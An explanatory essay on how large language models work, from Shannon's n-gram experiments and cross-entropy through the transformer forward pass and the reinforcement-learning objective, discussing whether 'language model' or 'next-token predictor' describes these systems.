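# Are large language models mostly language models, and what do their weight matrices hide?

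## Language models and the arithmetic inside them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the technology famous at the end of 2022, and systems of the same kind now write software, solve mathematical problems and operate other programs. Their developers still begin by training them to predict text, so people disagree about whether "language model", or the blunter "next-token predictor", still describes what these systems are. People also disagree about how to describe the insides of a trained model, which are mostly matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. Researchers often call these matrices inscrutable, even though anyone with a copy of the model can look up every number and repeat every operation.

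Both disputes rest on a fairly small amount of mathematics, some of it from information theory, a field that took shape in the 1940s.

### From word counts to GPT

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, start from the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". Most readers expect "blue", "green" or "clear", and hardly anyone expects "refrigerator". A language model, in the technical sense, is a system that puts numbers on such expectations by assigning probabilities to sequences of tokens. A token is one item of a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. Douglas (2023), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of "supersymmetrization", which splits naturally into "super", "symmetry" and "ization". The vocabulary of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 tokens, and Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models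 and the entropy of English*, measured an average of 4.79 characters per token on ordinary web text.

A probability for a whole text sounds like a different thing from a probability for the next token, but the chain rule of probability makes them equivalent:

$$P(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n) = P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1)\,P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2)\cdots P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

The probability of "the cat went outside" is the probability that a text starts with "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times that of "went" after "the cat", times that of "outside" after "the cat went". A system that supplies all such probabilities therefore defines a distribution over complete texts. It can also generate text by repeatedly drawing a token from its distribution over the next token and appending it. The result is a sample from the distribution over complete texts.

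In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, treated written English as a source that emits one symbol after another, each with a probability that depends on the symbols before it. The mathematics doesn't require the symbols to be words, and his list of such sources also includes digitised speech and television signals. He then built imitations of English by hand, using more of its statistics each time. Letters drawn with equal probability gave strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When he drew words so that each followed its predecessor as often as it does in real English, he got "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". He did this by opening a book at random and picking a word, then opening the book at another page, reading until the same word appeared, and writing down the word after it. He stopped at pairs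 of words because the next step would have taken an enormous amount of labour.

Shannon's last imitation is a bigram model, the two-word case of what textbooks call an n-gram model. Such a model gets its probabilities by counting:

$$P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1}) = \frac{\text{number of times } w_1 \dots w_{n-1} w_n \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times } w_1 \dots w_{n-1} \text{ occurs with any next word}}$$

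Douglas remarks that three- and four-word versions of the counting method work better than one might think, but the method soon fails as the sequences get longer. A vocabulary of 100,278 tokens allows about 10<sup>15</sup> triples, and Douglas estimates that the whole internet contains something like 10<sup>12</sup> words. Almost any context of twenty words is new, and for a new context the formula gives zero divided by zero.

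A neural language model replaces the table of counts with a function that turns any context into a list of probabilities. Because the function varies smoothly, contexts that are similar in the relevant ways get similar predictions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the most successful design, the transformer, in 2017 for translation. OpenAI followed in 2018 with GPT, a transformer with 110 million adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next word. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3, trained on about 500 billion tokens, had 175 billion in 2020.

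Transformers are more like Shannon's models than the difference in size suggests. In his working notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, the statistician Shalizi (2023) points out that a transformer is a finite-order Markov model because it has a maximum context length. In such a model, the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. Shannon's bigram model has order one. Shalizi does not mean this as a dismissal, and adds that people had played with Markov models of text for decades without coming anywhere near the results of the current ones.

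### Scoring a prediction

The score used in training also goes back to Shannon. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and told the guesser the right letter after each attempt. In one run the guesser got 89 of 129 symbols right and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. Guesses improved with longer context. With no preceding letters, the best first guess is a space, which is right about 18 percent of the time. When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 of 100 trials.

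Shannon wanted these guesses in order to estimate the entropy of English. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a source, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Based on letter frequencies alone, English has an entropy of 4.14 bits per letter. Considering the previous letter as well lowers this to 3.56, and statistics over about eight letters lower it to roughly 2.3. Shannon concluded from the guessing experiments that up to 100 letters of context reduce it to roughly one bit.

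He also saw that prediction and compression are the same task. If a sender transmits a dash for each letter the guesser got right and the actual letter for each one it got wrong, an identical guesser at the other end can restore the passage. Better predictions make the message shorter.

A model does not have to guess a single letter, since it supplies the whole distribution, and so the score can be finer. It is the number of bits needed to encode the token that actually came next, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average over a text is the cross-entropy loss:

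$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens that actually came next in a text. The losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the mean loss is 2 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model did as well, on average, as a random choice among four equally likely tokens. Programs mostly use natural logarithms, which make the mean loss about 1.386, and $e^{1.386}$ is again 4. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 100,278 tokens would have a loss of 16.6 bits per token and a perplexity of 100,278.

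The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that after some context "blue" follows 60 percent of the time and "clear" 40 percent. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 0.97 bits, while one that overstates the more likely word, assigning 90 and 10 percent, has an average loss of 1.42 bits. No model's average loss can be lower than the entropy of the text, so a model's loss gives an upper bound on that entropy.

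Scheibner and colleagues call performance at Shannon's guessing game essentially the objective for training large language models, and they reran the game with four open transformers in place of the human. On web text, the loss per character was still falling slowly at contexts of around 10,000 characters, a hundred times Shannon's longest, and a growing share of tokens became almost certain. Text from several pages back therefore still helps to predict the next word, and training pushes a model to use it. Poetry was harder to predict and seemed to reach a plateau, though it is unclear whether that reflects the poems or the models' training texts.

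### One forward pass

A forward pass is the calculation that turns a context into probabilities for the next token. The sizes and formulas below come from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The description of GPT-style models, which omit the part of the original design that encoded the sentence to be translated, follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

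A program first cuts the Walden Pond sentence into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector for every vocabulary item, and each token's number selects its vector. In the original transformer each vector had 512 entries; in large models it can have more than ten thousand. These vectors don't record word order, so the original transformer added to each one a second vector, built from sine and cosine waves, that encodes the token's position. Other models encode position in other ways.

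Each token position now has one vector, and together these vectors form the residual stream. A transformer is a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.

Each layer has two parts, and attention comes first. It is the only step that moves information from one token position to another. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, eight in the original design, and each head has four matrices of its own. At every position $i$ the head multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ by three of them:

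$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The three vectors are called the query, key and value. To decide how much position $i$ takes from an earlier position $j$, the head computes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division the scores would grow so large that training would stall. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that no prediction can draw on the text it is meant to predict. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total of the exponentials. If the position of "beautifully" had only three positions to draw on, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67,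 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by its fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at position $i$.

Shalizi finds the word "attention" misleading because human attention is selective, while softmax gives some weight to every available position. He recognises the operation as kernel smoothing, a weighted average over similar cases that statisticians have used since 1964. Elhage and colleagues observe that a head's work splits cleanly into two parts. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what gets copied and in what form.

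The second part of the layer is the feed-forward layer, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), which treats every position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

In the original model, $W_1$ turns the 512 numbers into 2,048. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, and $W_2$ turns the 2,048 numbers back into 512, which are added to the stream. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. Each of the 2,048 intermediate numbers belongs to a neuron, and a neuron contributes only when its number is positive. Without ReLU, the two matrices would multiply out into a single 512-by-512 matrix, and the intermediate neurons would add nothing. The attention matrices of a layer hold about 1.05 million numbers and the MLP matrices about 2.1 million, so two thirds of the layer's numbers are in the MLP.

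After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary item, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "clear", "blue" and "green" were the only candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as before. Lowering the "temperature" makes the output more predictable by multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax. Doubling them gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The only random step comes next, when the program draws one token according to these probabilities. It then appends the token to the context and runs the pass again.

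| Step | Operation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | select a vector from $W_E$ | matrix product (by a vector with a single 1) |
| Queries, keys, values | multiply by $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | matrix products |
| Attention scores | dot products of queries and keys | nonlinear: the input multiplies itself |
| Attention weights | softmax | nonlinear |
| Head output | average the values, multiply by $W_O$ | linear once the attention weights are fixed |
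| MLP, in and out | multiply by $W_1$, later by $W_2$ | matrix products, plus constants |
| MLP, between | ReLU or a similar function | nonlinear |
| Normalisation, in each layer | rescale the vector to a standard spread | nonlinear |
| Unembedding | multiply by $W_U$ | matrix product |
| Probabilities | softmax | nonlinear |
| Next token | random draw or highest probability | not part of the network |

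Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, then, but it does not reduce to one big matrix, because nonlinear steps stand between the products.

A transformer with no layers between its embedding and unembedding can use only the current token to predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues show that the best it can do is approximate how often one token follows another, which makes it a bigram model like Shannon's. Full-sized transformers keep this direct path from embedding to unembedding, and it often helps with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but anything else these models can do has to come from the layers.

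### Weights, activations and the stages of a system

The numbers in $W_E$, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_U$, together with the learned constants, are the model's weights, or parameters. They start out random. The training program runs the forward pass on real text and compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. The mask allows predictions at every position at once. The program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. It repeats this over an enormous corpus.

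Activations are the numbers that the model computes from its weights while processing an input. They include the vectors in the residual stream, the queries and keys, the 2,048 neuron values, and the attention weights. Despite their name, attention weights are not parameters, because they change with every sentence. The same weights produce different activations in different contexts. The distinction between weights and activations matters for claims about reading a model, since a researcher may know what an activation stands for on certain inputs without knowing how the weights produce it.

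Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, consists of the next-token prediction just described and produces a base model. One of the four models in the study by Scheibner and colleagues is a base model that they trained themselves on web text and did not modify further. Most models that the public uses have also gone through post-training, in which developers train them on chosen examples of instructions and good answers, and on rewards. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a removable filter. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore behave quite differently.

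When training ends, the weights stop changing. A chatbot can still seem to remember last week's conversation because a program around the model stored a note and placed it in the context. That program is part of the deployed system, which combines the trained model with its standing instructions, sampling rule, tools and memory. If the model outputs a request for a web search, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the context for the next forward pass. Lin notes that such a loop can work as a controller that makes decisions, although every call to the model still produces a distribution over next tokens. The even-tempered "assistant voice" also comes partly from cautious instructions and low-temperature sampling, which a company can adjust without retraining the model.

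"Language model" can refer to a base model, to the same network after post-training, or loosely to a whole product, and a statement true of one may be false of another. Three questions about any such system also need separate answers: what its developers trained it to do, what it can do, and how it does it.

The losses and rewards that developers use show what a system was trained to do, but someone has to test it to find out what it can do. Douglas observes that researchers had no strong reason to expect a lower prediction loss to bring new abilities, yet GPT-3 and its relatives could write code from a plain description, while smaller models were almost useless at it. Shannon's guessing game shows why it is also hard to tell how a system makes its predictions. He let his subjects use tables of letter frequencies and a dictionary as well as everything they knew about English. A person who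 follows the story and a machine that looks up letter counts could both play under these rules, and nobody could tell from a single right guess which of them had made it.

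## What "mostly a language model" could mean

In the technical sense, a GPT-style network is entirely a language model, because it only computes probabilities for tokens. "Mostly" makes sense only if there is something to measure, and there are four candidates.

"Mostly a language model" could describe the function that the system computes, and an engineer can check whether the description fits by reading the program. In a bare network, every step helps produce a distribution over tokens. In a deployed system with a search tool and a memory, some steps are forward passes and the rest is ordinary software. "Mostly" may therefore be accurate for the product, though it is an understatement for the network alone.

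"Mostly" could also refer to the training data. Anyone who has the corpus can count how much of it is natural language and how much is program code, images or something else.

A third reading is that most of the training consisted of next-token prediction. Anyone with the training logs could check this after deciding whether to count examples or computing time. That choice matters more as developers spend more computing time on reinforcement learning.

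The last meaning concerns how much of the network's internal computation deals with language itself, such as grammar and word forms, and how much deals with facts, arithmetic or plans. Only experiments on the network's internals can answer that.

Even for the data, which look easiest to measure, the answer depends on the unit. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) compares the message "your bicycle has been stolen", which takes about 200 bits, with fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft, which takes about 12 million. A corpus could therefore be almost all video by size and still get most of its explicit statements about the world from text. A small share of the data can also have a large effect. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2021) discusses an experiment with a training set of 2.97 billion documents, of which 13.8 million, less than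 half a percent, were web pages containing some code. The largest model still solved about 60 percent of a set of simple programming problems in at least one of its attempts.

### The quarrel over the name

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained in September 2024 that large language models have little to do with language and that their name is just historical. He regards them as a general technology for modelling streams of tokens, which could equally be image patches, audio chunks, action choices or molecules. He would prefer a name like "autoregressive transformers", where "autoregressive" means that the model produces a sequence one item at a time, each conditioned on the items before it.

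He is right about the arithmetic, since no step of the forward pass depends on whether token 5,021 stands for a syllable or a patch of sky. But the complaint applies only to the everyday sense of "language". Veres quotes a formal definition from Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures*, in which a language is a set of sentences, each finite in length and built from a finite set of elements. Chess games written in notation form a language in that sense, and so do strings of DNA letters.

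Veres has the opposite worry, that the term "language model" claims too much. His argument starts with code. In tests from 2021, the model GPT-Neo made syntax errors in only 3 to 5 percent of its programs, although the best model tested passed fewer than 15 percent of the test cases on even the introductory problems. A written grammar defines Python's syntax, so a network's success with Python can't show that Python needs no grammatical rules. By the same reasoning, he argues, success with English can't show that English needs none. He concludes that success doesn't reveal what a language is, and that "corpus model" would be a more accurate name.

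He adds that a network's performance and biases vary with the texts its developers choose. Such bias may surprise people in a language model, but it is expected in a corpus model. Developers also filter web pages by their resemblance to edited sources such as Wikipedia. If "language" means whatever people actually write, they have no reason to discard messy pages, so discarding them implicitly introduces a standard of grammaticality.

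The Python argument shows that good output is weak evidence about the mechanism that produced it, but doesn't establish Veres's hypothesis that the network failed to learn the grammar.

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) make a more radical objection, denying that a corpus could capture a language at all. They argue that the usual claims about these systems rest on two mistaken assumptions. "Language completeness" assumes that a language is a finished, stable thing that a model could reproduce, and "data completeness" assumes that recorded text contains everything essential about it. Both fail, they argue, because language is something people do. A candidate at a job interview produces sentences, but also manages a relationship through tone, pauses and things left unsaid, and has something to lose. They call the missing elements embodiment, participation and precariousness.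 They compare language models to aircraft, which are impressive engineering but don't explain how hummingbirds fly.

That is a serious objection to calling a chatbot a speaker in the human sense, but a weaker one to calling it a model, because scientific models are always incomplete. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, give the example of Newton's account of Mercury, which predicts the planet's orbit closely but omits its magnetic field and doesn't explain how gravity travels.

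Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, defends the plain name at length. He concedes a good deal first. Networks like GPT-3 learn from hundreds of billions of tokens, which no child does. They could presumably learn artificial languages that no child could. And they learn from performance, the things people happen to say and write, when many linguists want to explain competence, the knowledge that lets people say them. All this counts against treating a network as a theory of the human language faculty. (The point about unlearnable languages may be weaker than he allows: Ladyman and Nefdt cite experiments by Kallini and colleagues in which a small GPT-2 struggled with versions of English altered in ways that no human language follows.)

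Grindrod argues that a language is also a set of conventions that a community shares, and that linguists can study it as such, whereas the objections assume that it is something inside one speaker's head. The borders of a shared language are vague, as Dutch shades into German, but economists also study wages in the north of England without an exact border. His argument then needs three premises, which he expects anyone who thinks of languages as conventions to accept: conventions belong to groups rather than individuals, they exist only if actual usage reflects them, and they include grammar, meaning and everything else linguists investigate. It follows that the best evidence about them is a large record of what many people have written. A network that predicts such a record well will have picked up the conventions, along with much else.

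"Model" then has its ordinary scientific meaning of a stand-in that researchers study in place of the real thing. Researchers still have to work out which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the language, and Grindrod accepts that the network's opacity makes this slow. He doesn't think every detail has to correspond to something. An underground map is useful even though its colours represent nothing about the tunnels.

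He objects to the name "corpus model" because a perfect model of a corpus would recite it, which developers regard as a failure called overfitting. They try to prevent it in training, and they test the network on material it has not seen. He also notes that post-training uses data from outside the original corpus. This second point is weaker, since a network that has learned from a corpus and then from human ratings could just be a model of both. Success on unseen text is stronger evidence against the name. Ladyman and Nefdt argue that a corpus is itself a sample of everything people write, and that a network that predicts text from outside its sample models more than the sample. They place language models between the two camps, as "neither mere corpus models nor full models of human cognition".

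Grindrod admits that networks also pick up large amounts of factual information, because facts help to predict text. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) makes this another objection to the name "language model", arguing that the networks model texts and, through them, the world as people have experienced it, so "cognitive models" would fit better now. The name made sense when programs could barely produce a grammatical sentence and grammar was what everyone wanted from them. So Grindrod has a good case that these networks are models of a language, but it leaves open whether they are mostly language models.

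### A text model on pictures and sound

Karpathy was talking about networks trained on any kind of token. Whether a network trained on text has learned anything that carries over to other material is a separate question. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having language models compress photographs and recorded speech.

Their method, arithmetic coding, applies Shannon's point that better predictions make a message shorter. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45 and A comes next, the interval shrinks to a width of 0.45. If the model then gives the letter I a probability of 0.6 and I comes next, the width falls to 0.27. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole sequence, and the wider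 the interval, the fewer digits that number needs.

Delétang and colleagues cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each piece was either a greyscale patch of 32 by 64 pixels from the large photograph collection ImageNet or a snippet from the audiobook collection LibriSpeech. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could learn about a particular picture only from the earlier pixels in that patch. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and audio.

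| Compressor | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters, trained mainly on text | 43.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| PNG | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia only | 215.8 | 228.2 |

The two large language models beat the specialised formats, which was a striking result in 2023. PNG did better on uncut data, with 58.5 and 32.2 percent, but still lost to both. The percentages leave out the model itself, which the recipient also needs. Delétang and colleagues report that Llama 2 is about 14 gigabytes and each data set was 1 gigabyte, so the compressed photographs and the model together take up more than fourteen times the photographs' original size. This makes Llama 2 impractical for shrinking a file of that size, but it doesn't affect the question of what carries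 over from text.

In the last row, a small network trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the pictures, so learning to predict text doesn't by itself teach a network to predict pixels. The large models had both more parameters and more varied training texts, and we can't tell from this comparison which of the two helped.

The audio result also depended on coarse recordings. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, note that the earlier work used 8 bits per sample, while CD-quality sound uses 16. On 16-bit LibriSpeech, Llama 2 compressed the data by a factor of 1.64 and FLAC by 1.74. Across twelve data sets, Llama 2, which was trained on text, beat FLAC only once, on 8-bit recordings of spoken digits. Long and colleagues also trained a far smaller transformer, with 90 million parameters, on audio,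 and it reached 2.11 on the same LibriSpeech data. At 24 bits, however, FLAC compressed better than even an audio-trained model, by a factor of 1.63 compared with 1.48, possibly because the finest bits of such recordings are mostly noise.

So text training gives a large network some general skill at picking up regularities in unfamiliar strings. Training on the right data gives much more of this skill, at a far smaller scale. As Karpathy says, the same network design may be usable whatever its tokens stand for, but how well a trained network performs depends on what they stand for.

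### Cases where the measures disagree

The measures can give very different results for networks trained on other kinds of token. Evo 2 was trained to predict the next letter of DNA, and other researchers have trained GPT-style networks on the moves of board games such as chess and Othello. These networks compute the same kind of function as GPT and learn by the same objective, but their training data contains no natural language.

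*Emu3* (2024) describes a more mixed case, a single transformer trained from scratch on text, images and video. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts pictures and video into discrete codes, and the transformer predicts the next code the same way it predicts the next piece of a word. This lets it continue a video clip or draw a picture from a description. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) calls the tokenizer the bottleneck of such designs, because it discards visual information before the transformer receives any, and finer codes make the sequences unmanageably long. Written text avoids this problem because it is already discrete.

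Some text models, on the other hand, never predict a next token. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, survey several families of them. A diffusion model such as LLaDA or Gemini Diffusion starts with noise in place of the whole passage and refines all positions together over several rounds until text remains. Some passages are still likelier to come out than others, so the model defines a distribution over texts, but it doesn't build that distribution from left to right. Halfway cases exist too. In multi-token prediction, which Wyatt and colleagues illustrate with DeepSeek-V3 among others, the network computes one summary $h_t$ of the text so far and predicts the next $k$ tokens from it at once:

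$$P(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_{t+i} \mid h_t)$$

BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which was widely called a language model, learned by filling in words hidden in the middle of a passage.

| System | Gives probabilities to tokens or token sequences | Natural language in the data | Learns by predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style base model | yes | most | yes |
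| Evo 2 (DNA) | yes | none | yes |
| Model of chess or Othello moves | yes | none | yes |
| *Emu3* | yes | part | yes |
| Text diffusion model | yes, indirectly | most | no |
| BERT | yes, for hidden words | most | no |

"Language model" and "next-token predictor" are therefore independent descriptions. Evo 2 predicts the next token, but hardly anyone would call it a language model in everyday English. LLaDA is a language model in the everyday sense, but it doesn't work by predicting the next token. Everyday usage seems to depend on the data a model is trained on, while the technical definition depends on what the model computes.

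Rothschild argues that language isn't just one kind of token among many, because only systems trained extensively on natural language reason well across domains. By this he means drawing sensible conclusions about physical causes, people's goals, numbers and so on, and combining them. Game-playing networks were superb at single games but needed far more practice than a person to learn each one. Training on video alone had not produced a network that could continue an arbitrary scene sensibly, despite the enormous supply of video.

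His explanation is that language compresses information. A sentence can state the one fact that matters and leave out details such as the thief's shoes and the colour of the wall. A model that predicts text chooses among far fewer continuations than one that predicts video frames, and those continuations differ in ways people care about. Using discrete symbols is not enough to produce this advantage, since chess notation uses them too but describes only chess.

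Rothschild says his view would be refuted by, for instance, a video model trained without language whose continuations showed a strong grasp of causes, agents and numbers. *Emu3* doesn't qualify, because its training included text from the start. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that people wrote the training text after observing and reasoning, so a network may benefit from the recorded results of human thought as much as from the compactness of language. Telling these explanations apart would require a large corpus that is as compact as language but that nobody had thought about in advance, and it is hard to imagine one. Under either explanation, the natural language in the data seems to be more than a historical accident, which counts against Karpathy.

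### The share of the machinery

Researchers need a way to tell language processing from other processing before they can ask how much of a network is for language. In 2024, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues proposed a distinction between formal and functional competence, inspired by neuroscience. Formal competence is command of a language's words and grammar. Functional competence is the ability to do things with the language, which takes reasoning and knowledge of the world. Rothschild imagines a "fluent idiot" with only formal competence. When asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it answers that birds build nests in many states.

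The code-writing models of 2021 were close to this. Their programs usually had correct syntax but often did the wrong thing. Veres describes a test that chained together trivial steps, such as putting a text in lower case and then removing its vowels. The success rate fell exponentially with the length of the chain. Current systems can write working software and have closed much of that gap. The fact that correct syntax came first suggests that formal competence is easier to learn from text, but it doesn't show that separate parts of the network are responsible for the two abilities. The same weights could support both, even if one took years longer to develop.

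Evidence from inside networks is more direct, though it mostly concerns small or old models. Ladyman and Nefdt report that Manning and colleagues searched BERT for attention heads that link each word to the word it grammatically depends on. The best single head got 34.5 percent of the links right, hardly better than the 26.3 percent from a crude rule based on word order, but particular heads did much better on particular relations. So BERT had learned a good deal of syntax but had no single grammar module. Ladyman and Nefdt also cite Lepori and colleagues, who removed parts of trained networks and found that the networks often split a task into subroutines, each carried out by its own subnetwork. This is evidence that different parts of a network do different jobs, but it doesn't show how many of those jobs are linguistic.

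To estimate how much of a network is devoted to language, an experimenter could borrow a method from brain research. The experimenter finds the units that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, switches them off, and compares the damage to grammar with the damage to arithmetic. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen units would serve as the control. If the network lost grammar but kept arithmetic, it would have machinery specifically for language. The result would still be hard to turn into a percentage, because the number of units found depends on the contrast used to pick them, and one unit can take part in several jobs. To complete "seven plus five is", a network has to handle both English number words and a sum, and whether the part that supplies "twelve" belongs to language or to arithmetic is partly the experimenter's choice.

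## Whether reinforcement learning changes what the model is

Nobody disputes that a base model is a next-token predictor. In 2026 several writers, among them the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and the journalist Kelsey Piper, argued that the label doesn't fit the models people use, because developers train them further for something other than prediction. As part of her case in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a base model, and it continued the sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, it continued that text too. Current chatbots answer the question and attempt the verse. Piper concludes that almost all their intelligent behaviour comes from the training after pretraining. A reader replied in the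 comments that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that later training only shifts the distribution, and that nearly all the information was already in the base model.

The GPT-2 demonstration is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-2 is old and, as Piper admits, a very weak predictor. Newer base models do answer questions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. One, Qwen3-14B, got 72 percent right without any reinforcement learning.

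Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using "next-token prediction" for three different facts. A GPT-style model emits one token at a time, and further training doesn't change that. This describes only the output loop, and is equally true of a person typing. In pretraining, the model also learns to match a recorded token, so each prediction can be right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and receives a score, with no recorded token to match. One can still say that the model "predicts" which token will lead to a reward, but its output is then a choice based on a prediction, like a doctor's decision to prescribe the drug most likely to work.

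In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander similarly distinguishes how a system was trained from what it does. He notes that evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but a monk uses his to keep a vow of celibacy.

So Piper is right about the later objective, and her reader about the output. Whether reinforcement learning makes the model a different kind of thing depends on how far the reward moves it from its pretrained state.

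### Two objectives

Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text $y$, and $y_t$ for the text's $t$-th token. In this notation, the familiar cross-entropy loss of pretraining, summed over a text's tokens, is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, usually minus a penalty for drifting from the model $\pi_0$ that the training started with:

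$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the answer to a prompt that the notation leaves out. The reward $r(y)$ can come from human ratings, or from a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Using a program in this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The KL divergence measures how far two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

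The important change is in which texts the training objective is averaged over. Pretraining uses texts from a corpus, while reinforcement learning uses texts that the model itself produces and gives a reward only for the whole answer. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this change as a likely source of the better reasoning of o1. OpenAI introduced large-scale training of this kind with o1 in 2024.

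The two procedures look much more alike in the computer. A popular algorithm called GRPO has the model write several answers to the same problem and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training program then adjusts the weights in the direction

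$$\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

The logarithm is the same one as in the pretraining loss, so a right answer acts like recorded text that counts 1.73 times, and a wrong answer acts like text the model should become less likely to write. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the wrong answers and runs ordinary next-token training on the right ones. This method is both reward-driven learning and next-token prediction, so it is hard to draw a clean line between a predictor and something else at this stage of training.

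### The base model times the reward

The reward objective has an exact solution if the probability of every possible answer can vary freely. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Put this in place of $r(y)$ in $J$, and the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel:

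$$J(\theta) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\theta$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. This optimal model $\pi^*$ is the base model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

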